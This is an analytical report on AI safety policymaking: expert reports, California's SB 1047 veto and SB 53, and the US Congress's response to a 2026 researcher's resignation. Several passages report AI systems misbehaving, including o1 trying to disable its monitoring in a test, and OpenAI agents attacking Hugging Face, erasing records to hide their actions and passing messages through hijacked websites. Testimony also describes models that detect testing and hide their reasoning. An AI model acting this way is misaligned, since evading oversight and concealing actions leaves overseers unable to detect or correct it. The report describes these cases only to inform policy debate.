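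Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) updated the report the following year with contributors from 13 countries, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and Huawei. These companies rarely put their employees' names to a shared safety document, and they might not have done so if this one had proposed rules for them.

Even so, the new edition moves closer to policy. It calls itself "not a policy document", but it includes a note that sorts the research priorities by policy area and states what is at stake in each. The executive summary also argues that better methods won't be enough without stronger incentives and accountability for developers. Any list of priorities involves values, because money spent on testing for loss of control can't be spent on child safety research.

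Bengio sits on the steering committee here too, and several people who wrote the Singapore Consensus have also worked on the International AI Safety Report. A minister who finds the same warning in that report, the UN brief and the Singapore Consensus shouldn't treat it as three independent confirmations.

### The NeurIPS proposal

Bommasani distinguishes between summarising evidence and forming a consensus. The International AI Safety Report summarises evidence and can record existing agreement, but he thinks nobody has a proper process for forming a consensus. The NeurIPS conference drew more than 16,000 people in 2024, and he argues that AI researchers respect it more than they do government summits. He proposes starting cheaply there, with a standing working group, a special track for papers, and debates with surveys before and after the conference.

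This would prevent governments from influencing the wording, but companies could still influence it, because they fund NeurIPS and send many of its participants. Bommasani thinks conflict-of-interest rules like those for reviewing papers could address the problem. But governments would have no stake in the result and might find it easy to ignore. A conference of AI researchers would also need outside help with questions about biology or labour markets.

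He suggests beginning with topics that depend heavily on technical expertise, such as which tests of a model are reliable and which models a law should cover. The first is a good choice, but the second soon requires value judgements. For example, a rule might apply to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, such as the 10^26 operations in a Biden administration order. Researchers can estimate how many dangerous models a given limit would miss and how many harmless ones it would catch. But choosing the limit means deciding how many needless inspections to accept to avoid missing one dangerous model, which is the same disagreement the ministers had about R and L.

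## California: from a vetoed bill to an expert report and a law

In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an AI safety bill, saying that such a law had to be based on science, and asked three experts to lead a report. They published it in June 2025, and Newsom signed a much narrower law exactly a year after the veto. Legislative staff described the new bill in detail at several stages, and their descriptions show that some of the report's recommendations were added to the text and a few of those were later removed.

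### The vetoed bill

State senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 covered AI models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis of the later bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, summarises SB 1047's requirements. Developers would have had to write a safety protocol before training such a model, keep the ability to shut it down, assess its risks and let outside auditors check their safeguards. They couldn't have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), a new state board would have overseen developers, and the attorney general could have held them liable for harm. SB 1047 would also have required incident reporting and protected whistleblowers.

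Well-known researchers took opposite sides. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig publicly supported the bill. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, opposed it. Li argued that the bill would hold developers responsible for what other people did with their models and hurt academic and open-source work.

The state Assembly passed the bill by 41 votes to 9, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047 that aims to prevent AI disasters*. Business groups then urged Newsom to veto it. The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) said afterwards that the bill would have stifled innovation and threatened the state's position as a global hub.

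### Newsom's reasons

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting. But he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not it was used in a high-risk setting. He wrote that any California law "must be based on empirical evidence and science", including an analysis of where AI's capabilities were heading.

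Newsom's complaint about large models is hard to reconcile with the law he signed a year later, which also starts at 10^26 operations and reserves its main duties for companies with annual revenues above $500 million. Political pressure may explain part of the veto. KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* reports that SB 1047 was the top target of Silicon Valley lobbyists that session and made prominent California politicians such as Nancy Pelosi nervous about upsetting the industry. Newsom, under pressure from both sides, could still have sincerely wanted better evidence and more time.

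### How the working group was led and consulted

Newsom chose the three leaders himself: Li; Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former state supreme court judge who runs the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill* reported the plan alongside the veto. Scholars from the leaders' three institutions did much of the writing.

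One of the three had therefore opposed the bill that Newsom had just vetoed. Bengio and Lessig, who had supported it, were among 24 outside reviewers of the draft. The group published that draft in March 2025 with a feedback form, and more than 60 people and organisations responded. Academia, industry and civil society each supplied at least a quarter of the responses. The final report summarises the responses without names, which may have encouraged frankness but makes it impossible to tell whose comments led to which changes.

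### What the report recommended

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) sets out eight principles under the motto "trust but verify" and takes no position on any particular bill. Under the first three, policy should balance benefits against material risks, draw on many kinds of evidence, and recognise that early choices are hard to reverse. The other five deal with whom a state's rules should cover and how the state could learn more about what AI companies are doing.

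Part of the case for disclosure is that companies reveal little. In a 2024 index, major developers scored an average of 31 percent for openness about how they reduce risks and 15 percent for openness about their models' effects once in use. Bommasani and colleagues want companies to publish more about their training data, safety practices, security, testing and the uses of their models.

They also think the evidence of danger grew after the veto. OpenAI had said its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats, and Anthropic had added safeguards to a model because it couldn't rule out that they were needed. Much of this evidence came from the companies, which is one reason the report treats independent checks as essential.

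The report explains several ways to write each rule, along with their drawbacks, so a legislator could use much of it directly in a draft bill. It doesn't quite fill the honest broker's role, because it doesn't compare options such as mandatory licensing, liability and doing nothing.

### From the report to SB 53

Wiener had introduced SB 53 in February 2025, before the group published anything. Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law* reports that he said at the time he was "closely monitoring" its work. The state Senate voted 37 to 0 for an early version that dealt with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster called CalCompute. Three weeks after the final report, Wiener announced amendments that turned it into a much broader transparency bill. Encode AI (2025), one of the bill's sponsors, said the amendments would write the group's recommendations into law.

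The Assembly committee added more provisions in July, several of them explicitly to carry out the report. By September, many were weaker. The table compares the report with the bill's July text, including the committee's changes, and with its September text.

| Subject | Report, June 2025 | Bill, July | Bill, September | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Publish safety and security practices, test results, data sources and uses | Publish a safety protocol and the results of risk assessments | Publish a safety framework and summaries of assessments | Adopted in part, then weakened |
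| Incident reporting | Mandatory for developers, voluntary for users, with a narrow definition at first | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat | Same deadlines, but most incidents count only if they cause harm | Mostly adopted |
| Whistleblowers | Consider including contractors and dangers that break no law | Employees and contractors | Only employees who work on safety risks, but including dangers that break no law | Already in the first draft, later narrowed |
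| Third-party assessment | Independent testing, with legal protection for testers | Annual audits from 2030 | Companies describe how they use outside assessors | Audits dropped, legal protection left out |
| Thresholds | Don't rely on computing power alone, and keep definitions adaptable | 10^26 operations and $100 million in revenue; attorney general can update the definition | 10^26 operations, with most duties starting at $500 million in revenue; a state department can only suggest updates | Adopted in part, then weakened |

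The July bill and the expert report are closest in wording on outside testing. Bommasani and colleagues said the public should know how much time and access testers had before a model's release, whether they were independent, and whether the company restricted what they could disclose. The July bill required companies to publish almost exactly this. By September, companies only had to summarise "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved".

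A second similarity between the report and the July bill was better preserved in the law. The report says that a good threshold is one that companies can apply early, people know how to measure, and outsiders can verify. Under the July bill, the attorney general had to consider how early and easily a company could tell whether the law covered it, and whether others could check. The attorney general later lost the power to change the definition, and the state's Department of Technology must instead recommend updates to the legislature every year. The definition can still be adapted, but more slowly.

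The revenue threshold follows the report less closely. Bommasani and colleagues generally advise against thresholds based on a company's size, because a small firm can build a dangerous model, as the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek suggests. But they accept that exempting small companies makes sense if the aim is to protect start-ups, which is the reason the committee gave. SB 53 handles this fairly sensibly by still requiring smaller developers above the computing limit to report incidents and publish some basic information.

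The final law requires a large developer to publish its own framework and comply with it. Because the law sets no safety standard, a company that promises little has little to comply with. The same committee's September analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), calls this a "very light-touch approach". It says lawmakers narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns, including by cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Companies also no longer had to publish their assessments of risks from models they use internally, and could instead send confidential summaries to the state's emergency office.

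### Whether the report changed the law or justified it

Both politicians credited the report. Wiener told the committee that his bill was "drawing recommendations" from it. The California Governor's Office release *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) describes the law as "responsive to the recommendations in the report". Chayes, Cuéllar and Li were more guarded, saying in the same release that the law "moves us towards" the principles they had set out.

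These statements are weak evidence that the report influenced the bill. Wiener needed the signature of the governor who had asked for the report, and Newsom needed to explain why he was signing this bill after vetoing Wiener's earlier one. Both would probably have cited the report even if nobody had used it to write the bill.

The wording is better evidence, because the provisions on testers' access and on updating thresholds are too close to the report to be a coincidence. The committee also said it had added audits to implement the group's advice. This is instrumental use, and a clearer case of it than anything in the record of ControlAI's campaign or the International AI Safety Report.

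Supporters also used the report symbolically, to defend the eventual compromise. According to a hearing transcript published by CalMatters, the final amendments came out of negotiations with the governor's administration and other interested parties. Adam Billen, who spoke for the bill at the hearing, said the amendments brought it closer to the group's recommendations. The new duties for smaller developers did, but the same round of changes removed the audits. People could cite the report for either version because it gave general principles and left the details to legislators.

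A transparency law might have passed without the report. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action promised to keep working on AI safety legislation, in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024). Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action later sponsored SB 53, and Wiener had a new bill ready within five months of the veto. But Newsom would have been less likely to sign it without the report.

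### What the governor's request added

Most of the report's recommendations were already public in 2024. That March, over 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter asking for legal protection for independent testers. Current and former employees of AI companies called for a right to warn the public. Leading developers made commitments on public transparency at a summit in Seoul. SB 1047 covered safety protocols, incidents, whistleblowers and audits.

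By requesting the report, Newsom committed himself in advance to taking its arguments seriously. He had told the legislature that evidence was missing and had picked the people who would supply it. If he had then vetoed a moderate bill that followed their advice, he would have had to say that his own experts were wrong. An unsolicited report with the same contents would not have put him under that pressure.

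The choice of people probably mattered as well. Technology companies would have found it hard to dismiss a report led by Li as the work of SB 1047's supporters, while Bengio's involvement as a reviewer made it harder for those supporters to call it an industry document. Such trust comes more from the group's membership than from frequent meetings. Bommasani and colleagues don't describe any meetings between the group's leaders and Newsom's staff, so it's hard to say how much personal contact contributed.

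The group's standing wasn't enough to keep the audits in the bill, even though independent assessment is half of "trust but verify". Disclosure was easier to accept, since many large developers already published something similar, and Anthropic supported the bill. Legislators seem to have followed the report most closely where its advice burdened companies least.

### Independent assessment returns in 2026

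In September 2026 Newsom signed SB 813, by state senator Jerry McNerney, which creates a system for independent organisations to assess AI models. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from McNerney's office, says the law codifies "one of the primary recommendations" of the governor's panel. Assessors must have suitable expertise, use credible methods and be independent of the companies they assess. Working groups will help identify safety standards. The law takes effect in January 2027.

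SB 813 does address a problem raised in the report, that there were few qualified assessors and no agreed standards for them. The committee had given a similar reason in 2025 for delaying SB 53's audits until 2030. But those audits would have applied to every large developer, while SB 813's assessments are voluntary, so a company that expects an unflattering result can decline one. McNerney's account of the law also doesn't mention the legal protection for outside researchers that Bommasani and colleagues wanted.

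The report was still influencing arguments about legislation 15 months after its publication. But McNerney also pointed to new warnings that week about AI agents, so events may have influenced the timing of the signature as much as the experts did.

### How much evidence a legislature should demand

Newsom had asked for empirical evidence, and Bommasani and colleagues responded partly by arguing that more kinds of evidence should count. They say the science of testing AI is too immature for legislators to insist on an equivalent of medicine's randomised trials, so legislators should also consider historical comparisons, simulations and tests in which researchers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. They write that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would cause enormous harm.

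The report relies on three main historical cases. Researchers had warned about poor computer security for years before 1988, when a student's program, the Morris worm, spread through 5 to 10 percent of the machines on the internet in a day. By then the insecure design was difficult to change. Tobacco companies publicly cast doubt on the link between smoking and disease while their own research confirmed it. Energy companies did the same with global warming, which ExxonMobil's scientists had modelled with 63 to 83 percent accuracy.

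In a 2025 paper on the pitfalls of evidence-based AI policy, Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell drew on the examples of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries to warn that companies can use calls for more evidence to delay regulation. They also warned that a very high standard of evidence leads governments to neglect risks that are hard to study. The problem is worse when the companies hold most of the evidence, because a developer that publishes nothing about its tests can truthfully say there is no public evidence that its models are dangerous.

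This is a good reason to ask who benefits from a demand for proof, but it doesn't show how much proof is enough. People can also ask for evidence in good faith. Newsom's demand delayed legislation by a year, and the eventual law was much weaker than the bill he vetoed, but he did sign it.

Opponents of legislating on speculative harms also have a reasonable case. According to the committee's July analysis, they think the evidence is too limited to justify regulation and that premature safeguards could stifle innovation. The historical cases only partly address these objections. Studies had already found higher death rates among smokers by the 1950s, so the tobacco case is a stronger argument against hiding evidence of harm than for acting before any harm occurs. Climate models predicted temperatures that scientists could later measure, but there is no comparable record for predictions that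 people will lose control of AI.

The AI experiments in the report can also be interpreted in more than one way. In one, OpenAI's o1 model tried to disable its monitoring 5 percent of the time after researchers led it to believe that it was being watched and would be shut down. Bommasani and colleagues concede that such results probably don't show an immediate risk. The results are evidence that a model can behave this way, but a legislator can't use them to estimate how often it would do so in ordinary use or how much damage would follow.

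The selection of cases is also a problem. Two of the three main cases involve companies that hid dangers that proved real, and the third involves warnings that came true. A fairer test would include feared technologies that turned out to be harmless and early laws that did more damage than the danger they addressed. The report's point about early choices also applies to legislation, because a badly chosen legal definition can be as hard to remove as a badly designed network.

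Evidence-generating policy is one way to act despite this disagreement. The California report recommends it, and Bommasani and another group of co-authors argued in *Science* in 2025 that policy should help produce scientific evidence as well as use it. Researchers can't fill every gap in the evidence by themselves. In his proposal for the NeurIPS conference, Bommasani points out that the conference received over 25,000 submissions in 2025, yet very little is known about what people use AI models for. Most of that information is available only to the companies.

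Disclosure rules also burden developers less than a ban on releasing a model, so legislators can support them even if they think a catastrophe is quite unlikely. This probably helps explain why SB 53 became law after SB 1047 was vetoed.

The law is less certain to produce the right evidence. If someone stole the core files of a dangerous model, SB 53 would require the developer to report the theft as a critical safety incident only if it led to death or injury. Aviation regulators learn a lot from near misses, which California's definition mostly leaves out. It does include cases where a model deceives its developer outside a test in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Otherwise, the state will mainly hear about harms that have already happened, although its own experts advised it not to wait for them.

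The first official summary of reported incidents is due in January 2027. If it lists very few, legislators won't know whether the models are safe or the definition of an incident is too narrow. The law also doesn't specify what they should do if it lists many. Bommasani and colleagues didn't propose a level of evidence that would justify mandatory audits or a power to stop a release, so the legislature will have to decide how much is enough when the reports arrive, probably while the same companies and campaign groups argue over what the reports mean.

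## The US Congress after researchers' public warnings in September 2026

In September 2026, a researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and posted a warning on the social network X. Dozens of members of Congress then called for action on AI within three days. Other people had spent years trying to interest Congress in the same risks, so the episode gives some idea of what sudden attention can add to that slower work. By early December there had been letters, a hearing and several bills, but Congress hadn't passed a law on the dangers Coxon described.

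### From the Hugging Face attack to a resignation

In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and detailed reports followed in August. The agents had tried to hide their actions by erasing records, according to NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026).

On 4 September, Irwin (2026) wrote in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* that politicians were focused on other things. News of another incident broke the same day, in which OpenAI agents had hacked a German website and used it as a message board. One exception in Congress was Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, who joined the Democratic congressman Greg Casar that week to announce a bill to ban superintelligence.

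Coxon resigned four days later. He wrote that AI developers "earnestly believe" their technology could wipe out humanity before the decade ends. Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, publicly agreed and put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years at more than 10 percent. Another Anthropic employee, Samuel Marks, said developers keep building AI partly for commercial reasons and partly because they believe they are racing less responsible rivals, as Common Dreams reported.

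The next day, the Republican senator Josh Hawley told OpenAI that his subcommittee was investigating the Hugging Face attack, and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal sent the company his own questions. Ro Khanna, a House Democrat, called for a new federal agency, and Anna Paulina Luna, a House Republican, wanted a special session of Congress. By 11 September, dozens of members, mostly Democrats, had called for urgent action, according to *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026). On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI said within hours that they agreed.

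### Policy windows

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon explained why governments suddenly take up issues they have ignored for years. He described three streams that run mostly independently. The problem stream contains conditions that people have come to see as problems, often because of a disaster. The policy stream contains proposals, which specialists may work on for years before anyone in power wants them. The politics stream covers elections, the public mood and pressure from interest groups. A policy window opens when a crisis or a change of government lets people connect the three, and it usually closes soon.

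Kingdon also distinguished between subjects officials are paying attention to and subjects they are about to decide on. This helps explain two claims from the same month. On 9 September, Lehane (2026) said in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that OpenAI, where he runs global affairs, wanted mandatory national safety rules. A week later, Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in *Congress' AI safety window is closing* that the window for Congress to act before November's midterm elections was "essentially shut". Members were paying attention, but the House had only four working days left before the elections and its leaders had no plans for a broad AI bill.

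### Why members reacted that week

The Hugging Face attack can't explain the timing by itself, because Congress had known about it for weeks. The Senate's recess doesn't seem to explain the quiet on 4 September either, since members responded to Coxon's resignation when neither chamber was sitting. The attack still mattered. Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to OpenAI about what its agents had done, and several other lawmakers had sent similar requests in the preceding weeks. More incidents were also coming to light. That week, six research groups said that agents had passed messages through at least ten other undisclosed sites (Stan, 2026, *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*).

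Coxon's resignation doesn't fully explain the reaction. Other employees had warned about safety before, but The Business Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers’ safety warnings* says the reaction was broader this time and included lawmakers who rarely push hard on AI policy. Two differences were that colleagues who had kept their jobs backed him up and that he spoke just after a real incident.

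Social media helped members respond quickly. Coxon's post spread rapidly on X, where several members responded. A member can write a post in a few minutes without asking staff to research anything, so it's not surprising that many early responses contained few details.

Amodei's essay came too late to have started the reaction, though it may have kept it going. OpenAI's call for regulation came earlier, on 9 September, and seems to have made regulation politically easier. The Democratic congressman Greg Landsman told Solender that everyone, "including the industry, wants to be regulated".

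The elections were eight weeks away, and 64 percent of Americans in a September AP-NORC poll thought AI was developing too fast. This gave members of Congress a reason to show public interest in AI, but they already had the same reason in August.

In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, credits the Hugging Face attack and Coxon's resignation with doing more than anything else to build support in Congress. This is his own judgement, but it fits the order of events. The attack had drawn only a limited response for weeks, and earlier warnings from insiders had drawn less than Coxon's did. Nobody can tell from a single episode how much each contributed.

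### How credible a departing insider is

Coxon gave up his equity in Anthropic when he left, which is good evidence that he was sincere, though not that he was right. He had spent four months at Anthropic and about three years in the industry. This experience put him in a good position to report what his colleagues believed, and Hubinger and Marks confirmed that part of his warning. His experience gave him much less authority on how likely a catastrophe was.

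Senator Ted Cruz and the White House adviser David Sacks also questioned Coxon's independence, sharing posts that asked whether he had coordinated with non-profits that warn about AI and donate to liberal causes. Coxon said the decision was his own, according to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*. If he had planned his announcement with a campaign group, legislators would have less reason to treat his resignation as independent evidence, though his claims could still be true.

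Cruz's behaviour suggests that trust in the messenger isn't always necessary. He called the danger "scary stuff" on television and kept working on a bill, while sharing doubts about the man whose warning had put it in the news. Others objected to the size of the claim. A senior House Democrat told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong, and that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. But ControlAI had found many British parliamentarians willing to sign a statement that mentioned extinction, so legislators evidently differ a lot in how they respond to such claims.

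The estimates are easy to mix up. Hubinger estimated a 10 percent chance that AI kills everyone within a decade. Amodei had given a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly", which could include outcomes short of extinction. Both are personal judgements, and a congressional aide has no obvious way to check either.

### Whether politicians were hearing from a researcher for the first time

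Sam Silverman, a policy and communications adviser, said of Coxon's warning, "This is the first time most politicians have actually heard from a researcher." He cited no survey, and some senators had already heard from researchers. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell testified in July 2023 to a Senate subcommittee led by Blumenthal and Hawley.

Before Coxon resigned, a group of lawmakers had met privately with experts to discuss AI, according to an article on Rep. Min's website. The speakers it quotes include a former Pentagon official, a law professor and Robert Atkinson, the founder of a technology think tank. Atkinson told the lawmakers, "I don't think it's going to kill us," but wanted the government to fund AI safety research seriously. A lawmaker could learn a lot about AI policy at a session like that without meeting anyone who builds or tests the systems.

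Early accounts of outreach also make the claim more plausible. In 2023, most people working on AI governance seem to have written papers and rarely met policymakers. Those who did meet them focused more on the executive branch than on Congress. Before GPT-4 was released that March, many had thought anyone who brought up extinction would look crazy. At least one advocate was meeting congressional staff partly to get introductions to other people, and some observers thought policy work required the charm of a professional comedian. These are a few participants' impressions, but they suggest regular contact with Congress was quite new.

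Silverman's phrase "heard from" also covers many kinds of contact. Most members who reacted to Coxon had presumably read his post or seen it in the news. That is very low-quality contact by the standards of the brokerage trials, because it gives members no chance to ask what a warning means for a particular bill.

### The private Senate briefing

Sanders invited senators to a private, bipartisan briefing on 16 September, where they could ask questions. The speakers were Geoffrey Hinton; Max Tegmark, the physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute; and Ajeya Cotra, an independent researcher who had investigated the Hugging Face attack. Stan notes that nobody from the major AI companies was due to speak. Hinton had scientific standing of his own, whereas ControlAI's staff had to rely on that of others, and Cotra could explain what the agents had done.

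When asked how long lawmakers had to act, Hinton said, "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year." He called the attack a "little Chernobyl". There is no transcript, so outsiders can't tell what the senators asked or understood. John Kennedy of Louisiana was the only Republican senator who came, according to Fourlis's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026). Sanders was campaigning for a ban on superintelligence, which may have put other Republicans off. But concern about AI crossed party lines. The day before, Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, had both spoken at a Future of Life Institute conference, according to The Straits Times' *Sanders, Bannon warn of AI dangers in rare left-right alignment*.

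On the day of the briefing, Kennedy asked the Senate to pass his AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent, a quick procedure that any senator can block. The bill would make developers of advanced AI build in a "kill switch" that the companies would control. *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) had reported his plans the day before, so he can't have got the idea at the briefing.

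Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected that such an open-ended requirement might cover search engines and the software doctors use for prescriptions. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligence instead. Kennedy replied that another study could mean more delay, according to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul had a point about scope, though careful drafting might have fixed that problem. It's less clear how anyone would ensure that a switch works on a system that has learned to hide its activity.

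### Kokotajlo's testimony

Hawley's subcommittee held a public hearing on 30 September. One witness was Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to forecast AI progress at OpenAI. He resigned partly because he had lost confidence in the company, and now runs the AI Futures Project, a small research non-profit. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (2026), he said that OpenAI and Anthropic plan to reach superintelligence by having AI take over AI research. He guessed there was about a 50 percent chance of such automation by the end of 2028.

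Kokotajlo worried most that people will find it harder to notice when an AI system pursues goals its developers didn't intend. He gave three reasons. Systems increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, so good behaviour in a test will be weaker evidence of how they behave elsewhere. Developers have been able to follow much of a model's thinking by reading the reasoning it writes out, but he said this was becoming less reliable. And systems that are very good at hacking might hide evidence of what they have done. He added that the agents in the Hugging Face attack had apparently scored reasonably well on tests of alignment, meaning how far a system does what its developers intend.

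He then made two recommendations. The first was much more openness about what happens inside AI companies. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, had investigated the Hugging Face attack, but OpenAI gave it only six days on its premises and didn't let it look into other incidents. The recommendation suited the committee, since senators can demand documents and question company staff under oath.

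The second was to move computing power away from automating AI research. Kokotajlo cited estimates that the two companies spend around half of their computing power on AI research and development, and suggested 10 percent as an example of a better level. He argued that this cut would slow the race and leave more computing power for safety research and customers. It would also need rules on what counts as AI research, which he couldn't cover in a five-minute statement. None of the main proposals in Congress seems to include such a cut.

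Kokotajlo was partly explaining research and partly acting as an issue advocate. He was open about which forecasts were his own guesses, and the attack gave senators a concrete example to consider alongside them.

### The President, the Speaker and competition with China

Trump dismissed the warnings as a "hoax" and posted on 14 September that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president. The day before, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that if Congress rushed into regulation in an emergency session, "we will lose the race to China", according to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*. He wanted members to talk to the heads of AI companies instead.

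Johnson's warning about haste is reasonable, because a law written in four days could easily contain mistakes that last for years. It is a weaker argument against bills that members had been drafting for months. The point about China is harder to answer, because if Chinese developers carried on while American ones slowed down, the world might face much the same danger with the United States in a weaker position.

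Critics of the AI race disagree about what to do. Sanders wants a treaty with China to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, while Bannon wants to cut China off from American chips, laboratories and investors. Wiblin thinks China may be able to steal the core files of American models. If so, building a better model faster wouldn't secure the American lead, and Congress could require companies to protect their models before training more powerful ones. That requirement might appeal to members on both sides of the debate over slowing down.

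The executive branch preferred voluntary measures. In August, the government introduced a voluntary security review of new models, but advocacy groups complained that it hadn't explained how the review works, according to IAPP. In September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord that involves internal and external auditors.

### What had changed by December

Democrats won both chambers in November, with majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. In Kingdon's terms, the politics stream had now changed as well as the problem stream. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites one exit poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. Because the question combined AI with data centres, many of these voters may have cared more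 about electricity bills than about superintelligence. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on construction permits that would also protect consumers from data centres' energy costs.

| Result | Stage of uptake |
|---|---|
| Dozens of members call for action on AI | Public position |
| Hawley and Blumenthal question OpenAI about the attack | Attention |
| Senators hear Hinton, Tegmark and Cotra in private | Attention, possibly understanding |
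| Hawley's subcommittee hears Kokotajlo | Attention, possibly understanding |
| Kennedy proposes a kill switch and Paul blocks it | Text, but of a bill and not a law |
| Trump and six company heads sign an accord | Text, but of a voluntary agreement |
| Sanders and Casar introduce their ban | Text, but of a bill and not a law |
| More than two dozen House members form an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus | Attention |

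The caucus may be one of the more useful results. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that it has leaders from both parties and that its members plan to help write bills and to investigate AI incidents quickly through their contacts in industry and government. A select committee on AI would have more power. The anonymous Democrat who thought Coxon was wrong supported creating one, because staff on other committees wouldn't have to spend time learning about AI. But some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against it to protect their own authority.

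The president's veto remained the biggest obstacle after the elections. Even if every Democrat supported a bill, it would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes usually required to end debate. Overriding a veto would take 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. Democrats also hadn't settled on a bill. WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* reported in December no clear consensus on the core ideas, or on whether federal rules should override state laws.

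### Which proposals were ready

Most of the serious proposals that members discussed in September predated Coxon's resignation. Hawley and Blumenthal had introduced a bill a year earlier that would require developers to give the Department of Energy information about advanced systems before deploying them. The FRONTIER Act, by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, was public by August. Six House members had proposed mandatory security audits in July. Sanders and Casar's proposed ban came a few days before Coxon's post. Kennedy's bill was newer, and Luna and Khanna had mainly proposed a special session and a list of steps.

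Long relationships with researchers probably helped produce some of these proposals. Hawley and Blumenthal had been hearing from AI researchers since at least 2023. Ted Lieu, who co-sponsored a kill switch bill in the House, had signed a statement on extinction risk long before the autumn. They may also have sought out researchers because they already cared about the subject. Either way, they were ready to contribute when their colleagues became interested, and Hawley had a subcommittee that could hold a hearing within three weeks.

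Relationships also affected who could comment on the text. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reports that people in Congress said in early September that only one bill had a chance before 2027. It was a draft by the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune, the Senate majority leader. They hadn't published it, but AI companies and advocacy groups were already giving staff their comments. A researcher who knew about the bill only from the news and had no contacts in those offices couldn't suggest a better definition.

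The sudden attention put pressure on these senators to finish their bill, but it doesn't seem to have changed its focus. Thune had said in July that the bill would deal with catastrophic risks, which Cruz described in September as biological or nuclear threats. Coxon, however, had warned about people losing control of self-improving AI. Klobuchar wanted developers to test their models with government experts, which might help with both kinds of risk, depending on what they tested for.

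Trahan's work on the FRONTIER Act may show influence on a bill's wording more clearly. In November she was adding rules on disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, which Hinton and Kokotajlo had both warned senators about. OpenAI had also raised the subject, so the change can't be credited to the researchers alone. Obernolte hadn't agreed to her version. He hoped to get a bill from the summer through the House before the Democrats took over on 3 January, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). That bill would give the federal AI testing centre $100 million a year, about ten times its current budget.

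A few days of alarm got dozens of members to take a public position at once, which years of meetings had not done. ControlAI needed well over a year to collect 125 signatures in Britain, although its signatories had at least agreed to a specific text. The older relationships were more useful when someone had to write a bill or call a witness.

Wiblin expects that overriding a veto would take another incident at least as shocking as the last. He thinks some people should build relationships and improve policy now, while others draft laws for use after such an incident, when many of the legislators involved will know much less about AI and the public will be angrier. This seems sensible given how much of September's debate relied on existing bills. But the next incident may be of a different kind, and legislators may pass whatever is ready, even if it would not have prevented that incident.
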